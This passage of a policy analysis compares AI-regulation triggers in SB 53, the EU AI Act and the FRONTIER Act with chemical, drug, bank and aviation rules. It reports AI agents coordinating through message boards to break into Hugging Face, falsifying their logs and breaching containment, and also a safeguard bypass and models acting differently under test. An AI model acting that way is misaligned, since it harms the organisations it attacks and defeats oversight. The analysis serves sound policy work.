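High harm thresholds also exclude most of the useful warnings. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because these are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. SB 53 covers near misses only when they involve deception. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

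Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI has also called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed the law.

A lower threshold could give officials more trivial reports than they can handle. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that legislators had not meant SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI developer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still has no settled definition of a reportable incident. The numbers so far seem manageable, though. A state agency could handle eighty reports, and officials could ask for a short form first and details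 only for the serious cases.

A harder problem is that a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Hugging Face's staff spotted the July intrusion before OpenAI did. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, so a victim could report one before the developer does. But the state only has to review reports from developers, and a victim may not know whose model attacked it.

Developers may also benefit from not looking for incidents. A company that monitors thoroughly will discover and report more incidents, and attract more attention, than a careless competitor. A reasonable-belief test only partly fixes this, because the company still has to learn the facts. Legislators could instead start the reporting deadline when a reasonably careful developer would have discovered the incident. Companies would then have a reason to monitor properly, though courts would have to decide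 what monitoring is reasonable in a field with few settled standards.

SB 53 provides few ways to detect a company that doesn't report an incident. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says that California will need to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

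### Why incidents are still a useful trigger

Incidents can reveal things that planned tests miss. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluation that runs one copy of a model at a time would not have shown that they could cooperate on this scale. The incident also exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's procedures that no benchmark measures, since staff saw a warning on 27 June and let the test continue.

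OpenAI concluded that hacking skills seen in simulations also work against real systems, but cautioned that the agents were running without the safeguards it uses in its products. The incident is therefore better evidence about the dangers of internal testing than about what an ordinary customer could do with ChatGPT.

Incident duties also put little burden on companies that have no incidents. They do not delay a launch, and a developer with an incident to report can complete California's initial form in an afternoon. Monitoring is a bigger burden, but a company running thousands of agents needs it anyway. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for addressing demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones, and expects the law's reports to help legislators write better rules later. They can do that only if they include events like the one at Hugging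 Face.

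## What can a government do once a model is found to be dangerous?

A finding that a model is dangerous can prompt an evaluation, or it can result from one and justify restricting the model. The EU AI Act provides for both. Under the Act, officials can question a developer without showing that its model is dangerous, test the model themselves if the answers are inadequate, and demand its restriction if the tests raise serious concern. The American proposals focus on stopping dangerous models and would give officials less help in identifying them.

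### How the EU can start an evaluation

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model above the 10^25 threshold poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on factors such as the size of its training dataset and its number of registered users. Under Article 52, the developer must wait at least six months after the designation before asking for a reassessment.

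Designation gives a model's developer the extra duties that apply to systemic-risk models, including testing the model and reporting serious incidents, whether or not anyone has found the model unsafe. If officials suspected that a cheaply trained model was unusually good at hacking, they could use designation to make its developer investigate.

The European Commission appoints a scientific panel of 60 outside experts. Article 90 lets the panel send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority, which would be 31 votes if all 60 members took part. With the approval of a third of its members, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer.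 The Commission does not have to act on an alert or a request.

The Commission would normally begin with Article 91, which lets it demand documents and information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model if that information is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. Article 93 lets it require safeguards when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation before a recall, but the Commission would probably struggle to defend a recall in court without one.

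A "structured dialogue" usually precedes such an order (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). During the dialogue, the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also impose these fines for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model.

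Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for access to a model's weights, source code and the infrastructure it runs on, including every level of access that the developer's employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging so that it cannot see which tests they ran. Outside experts may do the testing, but the Commission must take into account the experts' contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

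In an emergency, the same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must show urgency, a risk of serious damage and a prima facie (first-impression) case that the developer has broken the Act. Danger alone is not enough, but the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce those risks, so an obviously dangerous model would often suggest a violation.

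### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission has used its power to request information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers, mainly those not already in informal contact with the office. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others concerned copyright and transparency.

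OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. In the autumn, the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reports from Euronews' coverage in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirmed the requests on 25 November and said that the AI Office had asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. Members of the panel had contributed questions.

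None of these accounts mentions an Article 92 evaluation, a designation or an order under Article 93. At a press briefing on 11 September, however, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalling models. By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The companies may have given it access without the Commission compelling them to. Agence Europe reported in June that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to an earlier Mythos model.

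Staffing may be one reason for the slow start. The evaluation unit has 36 people, who would have to cover every systemic-risk model sold in Europe, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In late November the AI Office was still seeking experts' advice on "embedded evaluations", according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

The law may also limit what the Commission can do. The break-ins happened during testing, and lawyers quoted in the press argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the inquiry as the first test of the Act's limits. The exemption seems a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol than for OpenAI's unreleased research model.

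### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the House bill before the U.S. Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the department's Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement.

The power would apply to every frontier developer, including a laboratory with no customers, which the bill's audits would not cover. The power would cover development and internal use as well as release. But it would not cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however dangerous the model was.

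The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and the main reasons for it. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, officials must first prepare a technical assessment that applies them. Section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish methods, so the Secretary could apparently make a finding without a technical assessment.

In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order before making the full finding. This would require only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the risk left no time. The longest timetable for a provisional order served on 1 March would be roughly as follows.

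| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The provisional order takes effect |
| 11 March | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 10 April | Last day for the Secretary to rule on a request received on 11 March |
| 14 April | The Secretary makes the full finding and issues a final order, just before the provisional order's 45 days run out |
| 13 July | The final order's 90 days run out, unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

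A developer that wanted a quicker ruling could request the hearing on the first day. If the Secretary ruled ten days later, the provisional order would lapse within another week unless a final order replaced it.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order and give the developer the information behind it. But the Secretary would also decide the outcome and could choose the hearing officer. The developer could not go to court until there was a final order, except to bring constitutional claims, so it might have to keep a model switched off for six weeks before any judge looked at the evidence.

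The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. In practice, the judge would usually ask whether the agency's reasoning was defensible, not whether they would have made the same decision. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it.

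A developer might be able to get an order lifted without winning in court. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it when the developer meets them or when the risk is no longer imminent. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer a developer's application.

Orders could also be narrow. If a model's only serious danger was its skill with pathogens, the Secretary could restrict its use for biology until the developer added a particular safeguard, without affecting other users. By default, an order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so that a developer couldn't replace a suspended model with a smaller imitation. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to ten years in prison.

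An order would be much less useful after a developer had published a model's weights. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

### Anthropic's draft: persuading a judge first

Anthropic had been circulating a different proposal on Capitol Hill, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case there to block a model.

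Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent. It would also have to meet the casualty or damage thresholds in California's law and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or independent evaluators. If government scientists concluded that a model could guide a novice through making a virus, and the developer's scientists disagreed, the judge would have to decide who was right.

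| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model? | Commerce Secretary | Federal court, on the Commerce Department's petition |
| What does the court do? | Reviews a final order for serious error | Decides the case afresh |
| Who evaluates developers? | Federally licensed assessors, for the very large developers | Evaluators who register but set their own qualifications |
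| Can other federal officials step in? | Not on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk | No other agency or official could suspend a model |

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the court must consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public, but is not told to consider the harm of leaving it running. This criticism of the drafting is fair but perhaps less serious than it sounds, because a court that had found an imminent risk of 50 deaths would already know about that harm. The omission could still matter in a close case.

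The evaluators are a bigger weakness, because the department would probably rely on them for much of its evidence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators without licences to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would require evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but a cursory audit would find few such risks.

Critics also argue that the draft could leave the public less protected than it is now. It would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, and Hashim notes that the FRONTIER Act would not. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. But Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

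### The powers the government already has, and a "kill switch"

In June 2026, the Commerce Department shut down access to two models without either bill. It placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic said the controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them.

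The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals. Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored access.

The episode shows that officials can act quickly when they have evidence, but that export law is poorly suited to this purpose, since a restriction meant for some users cut off all of them. A section 8 order could have targeted the weak safeguard itself, although the Secretary would first have had to decide that the bypass created an imminent catastrophic risk. A method for finding software flaws might not meet that test unless someone could show how it would lead to mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss.

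The FRONTIER Act would probably not prevent a repeat. It would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model *because of* an imminent catastrophic risk. That rule would not cover an export order based on another national-security concern, so officials would have an obvious reason to describe their concern that way.

An order to stop a model is no use if the company cannot stop it. To address this, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July that would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown or other limits in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. The department's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

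A company without a working shutdown switch could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day. The duty to have a switch would apply before anything went wrong, and officials could test the switch in a drill. The power to order a shutdown is closer to an incident trigger, since a model that has escaped control may need to be stopped before anyone has worked out how much damage it could do.

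If Congress passed both bills as they stand, they might not work together. The FRONTIER Act would override any other power to restrict models on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, unless the law granting that power expressly referred to section 8. Homeland Security could therefore lose its shutdown power in the emergencies where it was most needed.

### Who holds the evidence?

The main objection to relying on findings of danger is that officials need evidence to make them. If no law has required anyone to test the model, that evidence may be in the developer's files or may not exist. The main US chemicals law had a similar problem: regulators needed evidence of risk before they could order the tests that would provide it.

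Outsiders sometimes find the evidence first. Amazon's researchers could test Fable 5 because they had access to it, and Hugging Face discovered an intruder in its own systems. But outsiders can't find such evidence about a model that only its developer uses, unless the model escapes. If a company's private tests showed that an unreleased model could design a dangerous pathogen, the Secretary would have full authority under section 8 to halt it, but would have no reason to do so without knowing the results.

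This dependence has already affected the EU. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). OpenAI later filed an incident report with the Commission about another case, in which its agents had used a wiki in Graz as a message board. Cornelißen reports that the Commission would not say when it received the report.

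The EU's graduated powers are a partial answer. Officials can question a developer under Article 91 without proof of danger, and they can test the model under Article 92 if the answers do not satisfy them. But a developer that never tested its model on pathogens can truthfully reply that it found no problem. Officials would then need another reason to choose that model for one of the few evaluations a small unit can carry out.

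Section 8 gives no power to demand access to a model or order a test. Other parts of the FRONTIER Act would supply some evidence, including incident reports and, for the largest developers, referrals from an IVO. The gap in evidence is widest for companies just below the top tier. A developer with $4 billion in revenue and $9 billion in AI spending over three years would undergo a yearly compliance audit, which need not test any model, but would not have an IVO.

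If a law lets the government restrict dangerous models but does not require developers to test them, it could also discourage testing, much as incident duties can discourage monitoring. A developer that searched thoroughly for dangerous capabilities would be creating the evidence for an order against itself. Compulsory testing would remove much of the incentive not to look. This is the best reason to use danger findings in addition to the other triggers rather than instead of them.

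### The case for a high bar

Officials could wrongly find a model dangerous because laboratory tests can exaggerate danger, especially when evaluators switch off the safeguards. A finding based only on such a test might halt a product that poses little risk in normal use. Critics of a demanding standard of evidence can reply that tests also miss dangers, sometimes because a model doesn't show its full abilities, and that provisional orders are meant to let officials act before they are certain.

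A mistaken halt could be very expensive, since hospitals, banks and software companies may all depend on the same model. Suppose a 45-day suspension cost the developer and its customers $2 billion. If it would prevent an attack that did $100 billion in damage, the suspension would be worth ordering whenever the chance of the attack was above 2%. If the attack would kill nobody and do damage just over the statutory minimum of $1 billion, the suspension would cost more than the attack. A single high standard of proof does not suit both cases. Narrow orders and a substitute model for customers would both reduce the cost of a mistake.

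Political misuse is the hardest of these worries to dismiss. The Commerce Secretary is a political appointee, and a provisional order served the day before a launch could hurt a company badly even if it lapsed six weeks later. Hashim describes Anthropic's draft as written by a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. He also quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone.

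The FRONTIER Act has some protections against an official who wants to use an order to punish a company. The Secretary must send Congress a copy of every order within three days, and cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts. But only final orders have to be published, and the official would control the first hearing. Anthropic's draft is stronger on this point, because an independent judge is a better safeguard.

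Its weakness is timing, because although federal judges can act within days in an emergency, the department would still have to assemble a detailed case, quite possibly from records the developer holds, while the model kept running. A law could instead let the Secretary stop a model for perhaps two weeks and then require a court to decide the matter without deferring to the Secretary. The government could then respond to an emergency immediately, and a company would not have to wait six weeks for an independent hearing.

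### What "imminent" leaves out

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This restricts officials less than it seems to, because "imminent" describes the risk rather than the harm. Under a literal reading, a risk is present as soon as a model could foreseeably contribute to a disaster, even if the disaster is years away. A court might reject that reading because it would make "imminent" almost redundant, and officials would then have to show that the harm itself was close.

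On the narrower reading, several serious situations might not qualify:

- A model can help make a pathogen, and nobody is known to be trying.
- Thieves have copied a model's weights but have not used them.
- A model with a hidden flaw is helping to train its successor, and any harm would come from later models.

Open weights are the clearest example of how the test can fail. Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights on Friday, and experts think criminals would need about a year to turn the model into a weapon. Thursday would be the last chance to prevent the harm, even though the harm itself would be about a year away. A test based on whether the opportunity to prevent the harm was about to disappear would cover this case and still exclude vague worries about the distant future.

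European law has less of this problem. Article 93 depends on how serious and well supported the concern is, and does not require the harm to be imminent. Only the interim measures require urgency, and the Commission could reasonably treat an irreversible release as urgent. However, developers get less certainty about when the Commission might intervene, and Anthropic's draft was apparently meant partly to give them that certainty.

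## How have these triggers worked in other industries?

Regulators of chemicals, drugs, banks and aircraft have used the same four triggers for decades, and their records include failures that AI laws are too new to have had. These records can't show which trigger suits AI. Nobody has regulated one industry under two triggers to compare the results, and AI models differ from older products in how fast they change, how many companies make them and whether anyone can recall them.

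### Danger findings: chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make companies test a chemical only after the EPA found that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. The EPA also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies would make a lot of it and people or the environment might be substantially exposed. It then had to write a regulation for the chemical and consider public comments. Officials said this took 2 to 10 years, according to *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2006), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

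About 62,000 chemicals were on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. By 2006 it had required tests on fewer than 200 of them. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that the EPA had complete test data for only six chemicals after 14 years. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) counted results for 22. The EPA had assessed 13 of those and judged three dangerous.

The need for evidence of risk before testing is only partly to blame, because the EPA could have relied on exposure instead, without any sign of harm, but would still have had to write a regulation each time. The EPA sped up after 2009, requiring tests on 34 chemicals in about four years. Even then, GAO's *Chemical Regulation* reported in 2013, a rule could take 3 to 5 years to finish and companies could take another 2 to 2.5 years to carry out the tests, a total of at least five years from the start of a rule to its results.

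A voluntary programme that began in 1998 covered more chemicals. Companies agreed to supply basic data on most of the roughly 2,800 chemicals produced in large volumes. This was less demanding than running new tests, because they could use existing studies or computer predictions. They also declined to sponsor more than 200 of the chemicals, and the EPA could require data on those only through the slow compulsory process. Voluntary testing of AI models has the same weakness, since the developer that refuses may be the one officials most want to examine.

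GAO suggested letting the EPA require test data once production of a chemical reached a substantial volume. Showing that production has reached a set volume is much easier than showing that a chemical poses a risk. The computing thresholds in AI laws work similarly, although most of them bring a developer under the law without triggering a test.

Congress chose a different remedy in 2016, letting the EPA order testing directly, without a finding of risk or exposure, if it needs the information for certain purposes, such as evaluating a chemical's risks. The amended law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, also keeps the old power. When the EPA uses the new one, it must explain the need in writing and normally start with simple screening tests.

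This made test orders legally easier to issue, but the EPA has issued few. By April 2026, its *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* had 15 entries for the decade since the reform, at least nine of them under the new power. The EPA had issued no test order since October 2024, according to the *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. Staffing is one likely reason. In 2023, GAO found that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals and had struggled to recruit staff for the work.

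Companies can still fight an order in court. In December 2019 the EPA gave priority to 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid used to make other chemicals. In March 2022 it ordered companies to test whether long-term exposure harmed birds' reproduction. An industry group sued. In July 2024, four and a half years after the EPA chose the chemical, a federal appeals court threw out the order, and the EPA had to justify the test again. Judge Henderson (2024) wrote in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. EPA* that the EPA had not publicly given enough evidence for requiring the test, and could not rely on material it had disclosed only after the lawsuit began.

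A US law that let officials order tests of AI models would probably attract similar lawsuits. The backlog would be far smaller, because there are perhaps a few dozen frontier models and only a handful of large developers. Delay would do more damage, because an AI company might replace a model several times during five years of rulemaking, while a chemical stays the same. Recall is difficult in both fields, since a solvent is hard to remove from groundwater and model weights cannot be collected from thousands of private computers.

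Chemical companies also had less reason to look for danger than the main AI developers seem to have now. Since 1979 they have had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical. The law did not require them to test it first, and Stephenson reported that they generally did not. The leading AI developers test new models before release, so the chemicals record is a better guide to how a reluctant company might behave under a weak law than to what today's largest developers will do.

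### Release: drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. This is a much stronger release trigger than any in the AI laws, because the company must show that the drug is safe and effective, and the FDA can refuse approval.

Drug approval is slow, but the FDA's review accounts for only a small part of the time. Wong, Mooghali and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times*, studied 340 drugs approved from 2015 to 2022. Drugs that went through the ordinary process took a median of 8.3 years from the start of human testing to approval, including 7.2 years before the company applied. Drugs in at least one programme meant to speed up development took a median of 7.0 years in total.

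The FDA now reviews new drugs much faster than it used to. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) reports that the median review time fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 law to 9.9 months after a 2012 law. The 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. AI officials might also shorten reviews by hiring more people, without weakening the tests.

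It is harder to tell whether faster approvals harmed patients. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) found that companies withdrew a higher percentage of drugs for safety reasons after the fees began, but the size of the increase depended on which years GAO compared.

Even years of testing miss many safety problems. In a 2017 study, Downing, Shah and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Their abstract is reproduced by katheride in *Hot Topics*, a library blog. By early 2017, 71 of the drugs (32%) had been the subject of a serious new safety action. The 123 actions were 61 prominent "boxed" warnings, 59 safety announcements and 3 withdrawals. The median time from approval to a drug's first action was 4.2 years.

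Some of these actions may reflect pressure to decide. Drugs that the FDA approved close to its own deadline had safety actions at nearly twice the rate of the others. Yet drugs with reviews shorter than 200 days had fewer than half as many as drugs with longer reviews. So fast reviews aren't necessarily careless, and some drugs are probably easier to judge. Together, the results suggest that a fixed deadline is more worrying when reviewers still have doubts as it approaches.

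Approving a drug on early evidence also leaves more to discover later. The FDA can give "accelerated approval" to a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect measure, such as whether tumours shrink. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 such cancer drugs (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. The study also counted milder label warnings, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 32% for all drugs.

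Drug trials can miss rare harms because they include too few people. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000, there is only a 26% chance that even one case will occur in a trial of 3,000 people (1 − 0.9999^3,000). If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will have liver failure. A widely used AI model can also fail in ways that are too rare to appear in a test. Evaluators have one advantage over drug researchers, because they can run a model thousands of times in an afternoon. But more runs won't help if the test questions don't resemble what users ask, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

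Congress responded to such late discoveries in 2007. Until then, most studies after approval were commitments that companies had agreed to. The new law let the FDA require them, either at approval or whenever it learned of "new safety information". FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2011) explains the steps. Suppose doctors start reporting heart attacks among people taking an approved drug:

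1. The FDA considers whether its existing reports and monitoring systems can answer the question.
2. If they can't, it can require a study, such as a comparison of patients' medical records.
3. If a study would not be enough, it can require a clinical trial, in which researchers decide who receives the drug.

The company must give a timetable and report on its progress. The FDA needs much less evidence for this than for withdrawing a drug, since a signal of serious risk can be enough. It can also act on information about chemically related drugs. An AI law could quite easily include a similar power. If one developer found that a training method had made its model deceive the people supervising it, officials could require tests of other models trained the same way, without waiting for each to misbehave.

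The power is only useful if the regulator follows up. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2015) found that the FDA lacked reliable data on safety problems and on studies after approval. The trade publication RAPS reported that over half of the FDA's reviews of company submissions, for about 1,400 studies, were delayed or overdue. The FDA has since introduced new tracking systems, and GAO considers its recommendations implemented.

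The FDA is a useful comparison because the number of products is similar. It approved an average of 45 new drugs a year after the 2012 law. Nine AI developers would release about as many models a year if each matched OpenAI's recent pace of about one every 72 days. But nobody could spend eight years testing a model that its developer expects to replace within months. A developer may also update a model every week, while a drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval. Pharmacies can stop selling a dangerous drug, though patients may still have some at home. A developer can withdraw a hosted model much faster, but can hardly withdraw a downloadable one at all.

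The drug studies also leave out the main benefit of a release trigger. They count problems that appeared after approval, but cannot count the patients who avoided harm because a company abandoned a dangerous drug during testing. The 32% is therefore not the failure rate of testing before release.

### Fixed dates: banks

US law requires regulators to give most banks a full on-site examination at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for well-run banks with less than $3 billion in assets. Examiners rate a bank's capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and sensitivity to market changes, and combine the ratings into a confidential score from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure).

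Economists have measured how quickly that score goes out of date. Cole and Gunther (1998), in *Predicting Bank Failures*, compared it with a statistical model that used the financial figures banks file every quarter. If examiners had not visited a bank for more than two quarters, the model usually predicted the bank's survival better than the score did. Hirtle and Lopez (1999), in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, found that examiners' private information still added something useful for 6 to 12 quarters. These results are compatible because an old examination can contain facts that no public figure reveals and still be a poor basis for deciding whether a bank is safe today.

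Silicon Valley Bank is a recent example of regulators finding problems and failing to get them fixed. Its parent company's assets roughly tripled in two years, from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. The Federal Reserve's own 2023 review, led by Michael Barr, found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. As early as 2020, examiners had noticed weaknesses in how it managed the risk of rising interest rates, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

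Examiners already knew about many of the bank's problems, so more frequent visits would probably not have saved it. They were slow to insist on changes, and supervision did not keep up with the bank's growth. The Illinois audits of AI developers could fail in the same way. An auditor might report the same weakness in a company's testing three years in a row, and nothing in the audit requirement itself would stop the company from releasing models during that time.

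Bank examiners also have more authority than those privately hired auditors will. They work for the government, can see almost everything in a bank and can order changes. Regulators supervise more than 4,000 banks, and there are far fewer AI developers, so the same number of staff could give each developer far more attention.

The quarterly figures may be the most useful part of bank supervision for AI regulators to borrow. Every bank reports them in a standard form, so officials can compare banks and notice a sudden change between visits. The AI developers' summaries of internal risk are also quarterly, but the state laws don't prescribe standard measurements for them. AI regulators would need to agree on a few numbers to collect, perhaps including scores on a common set of tests and the number of times a model evaded monitoring. This is difficult because tests go out of date as models improve,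 which makes scores harder to compare over time than bank deposits.

Regulators can often close a failed bank on a Friday and reopen it under new management by Monday, and deposit insurance protects most customers. Switching off a hosted AI model is just as quick, but no insurance scheme compensates people it has already harmed. Banking also has no equivalent to copying model weights.

### Incidents: aviation

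Aviation regulators require reports of many events in which nobody is hurt. Under a European regulation that took effect in 2015, pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others must report certain events within 72 hours, and their employers then have 72 hours to inform the authorities. If the event reveals a possible safety risk, the employer must also send a first analysis within 30 days and normally a final one within three months. Employers may not punish staff for what they report, except in cases such as deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence.

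This is broader than California's rule for AI incidents, which mostly applies only after someone has been hurt and doesn't require follow-up analysis. It also relies on many more people, since a pilot or mechanic at any airline could report a fault that the manufacturer wanted to hide. The AI laws place the duty to report on the developer alone.

Incident reporting did not prevent the crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia in 2018. On 28 October, the day before the crash, a faulty sensor caused the plane's flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew land safely. The crew's written report mentioned disagreeing instruments but left out the continuous stall warning and the emergency procedure they had used. Mechanics worked on the plane overnight without that information. It crashed the next morning with a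 different crew, killing 189 people. Indonesia's investigators later listed the incomplete report as one of the contributing factors.

Boeing had also held back information. In 2017 its engineers learned that an alert that should have warned pilots when two of these sensors disagreed did not work on most of the planes. The company decided that this did not affect safety and told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) only after the crash. AI developers will face similar choices whenever a law lets them judge whether an event is serious enough to report.

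The FAA reacted quickly to the crash, but its response was too weak. Nine days later it ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault. In December its analysts estimated that without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, according to documents that a committee of the US House of Representatives published a year later. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Over some 45 years, 15 crashes would average one every three years, which may have made a wait of a few months seem acceptable. The next crash killed 157 people in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first, when fewer than 400 of the planes were in service.

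China grounded the plane the following day, the EU the day after that, and the United States on 13 March. The first crash had triggered an investigation, an emergency order and a risk assessment, so the incident trigger had worked as designed. But no rule set the level of estimated risk that required grounding the planes. An AI law could have the same gap if it required a new evaluation after an incident but left officials to decide, under commercial pressure, whether the model should keep running until the results came in.

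Every MAX ran the same software, so a software fault found in one plane was present in all of them. Copies of an AI model share weaknesses in the same way, so a single well-documented incident can justify checking or pausing every copy, even if the others seem to be working normally.

Pausing a hosted model might also be cheaper than grounding a plane. The MAX returned to service in the United States at the end of 2020, after more than 20 months, but an AI developer might be able to add a safeguard or move customers back to an older model within hours. A model with open weights is harder to withdraw than a plane, because nobody has a register of its copies like the one aviation authorities had of every MAX.

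AI incidents would also be harder to investigate than plane crashes. A crash is obvious, and the flight recorders usually show what the aircraft did in its last minutes. A model that gave someone dangerous advice or broke into a network may leave no trace outside its developer's logs, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified their logs. For investigators to learn as much from an AI incident as they do from a crash, an aviation-style reporting system would need rules on what developers must record and how long they must keep it.

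## How soon would each trigger reach the same model?

Suppose that a large American developer trains a new frontier model. The company, the model and all the dates are invented.

- **15 February 2027:** Staff start using the model for the company's own research and coding.
- **1 May:** The company starts selling access to it.
- **1 September:** The company substantially modifies it.
- **10 October:** An outside researcher shows that the model can break into hospital networks unaided.
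- **20 November:** An agent running on the model escapes its user's control and shuts down equipment in a hospital, injuring a patient.
- **25 November:** The company discovers what happened.

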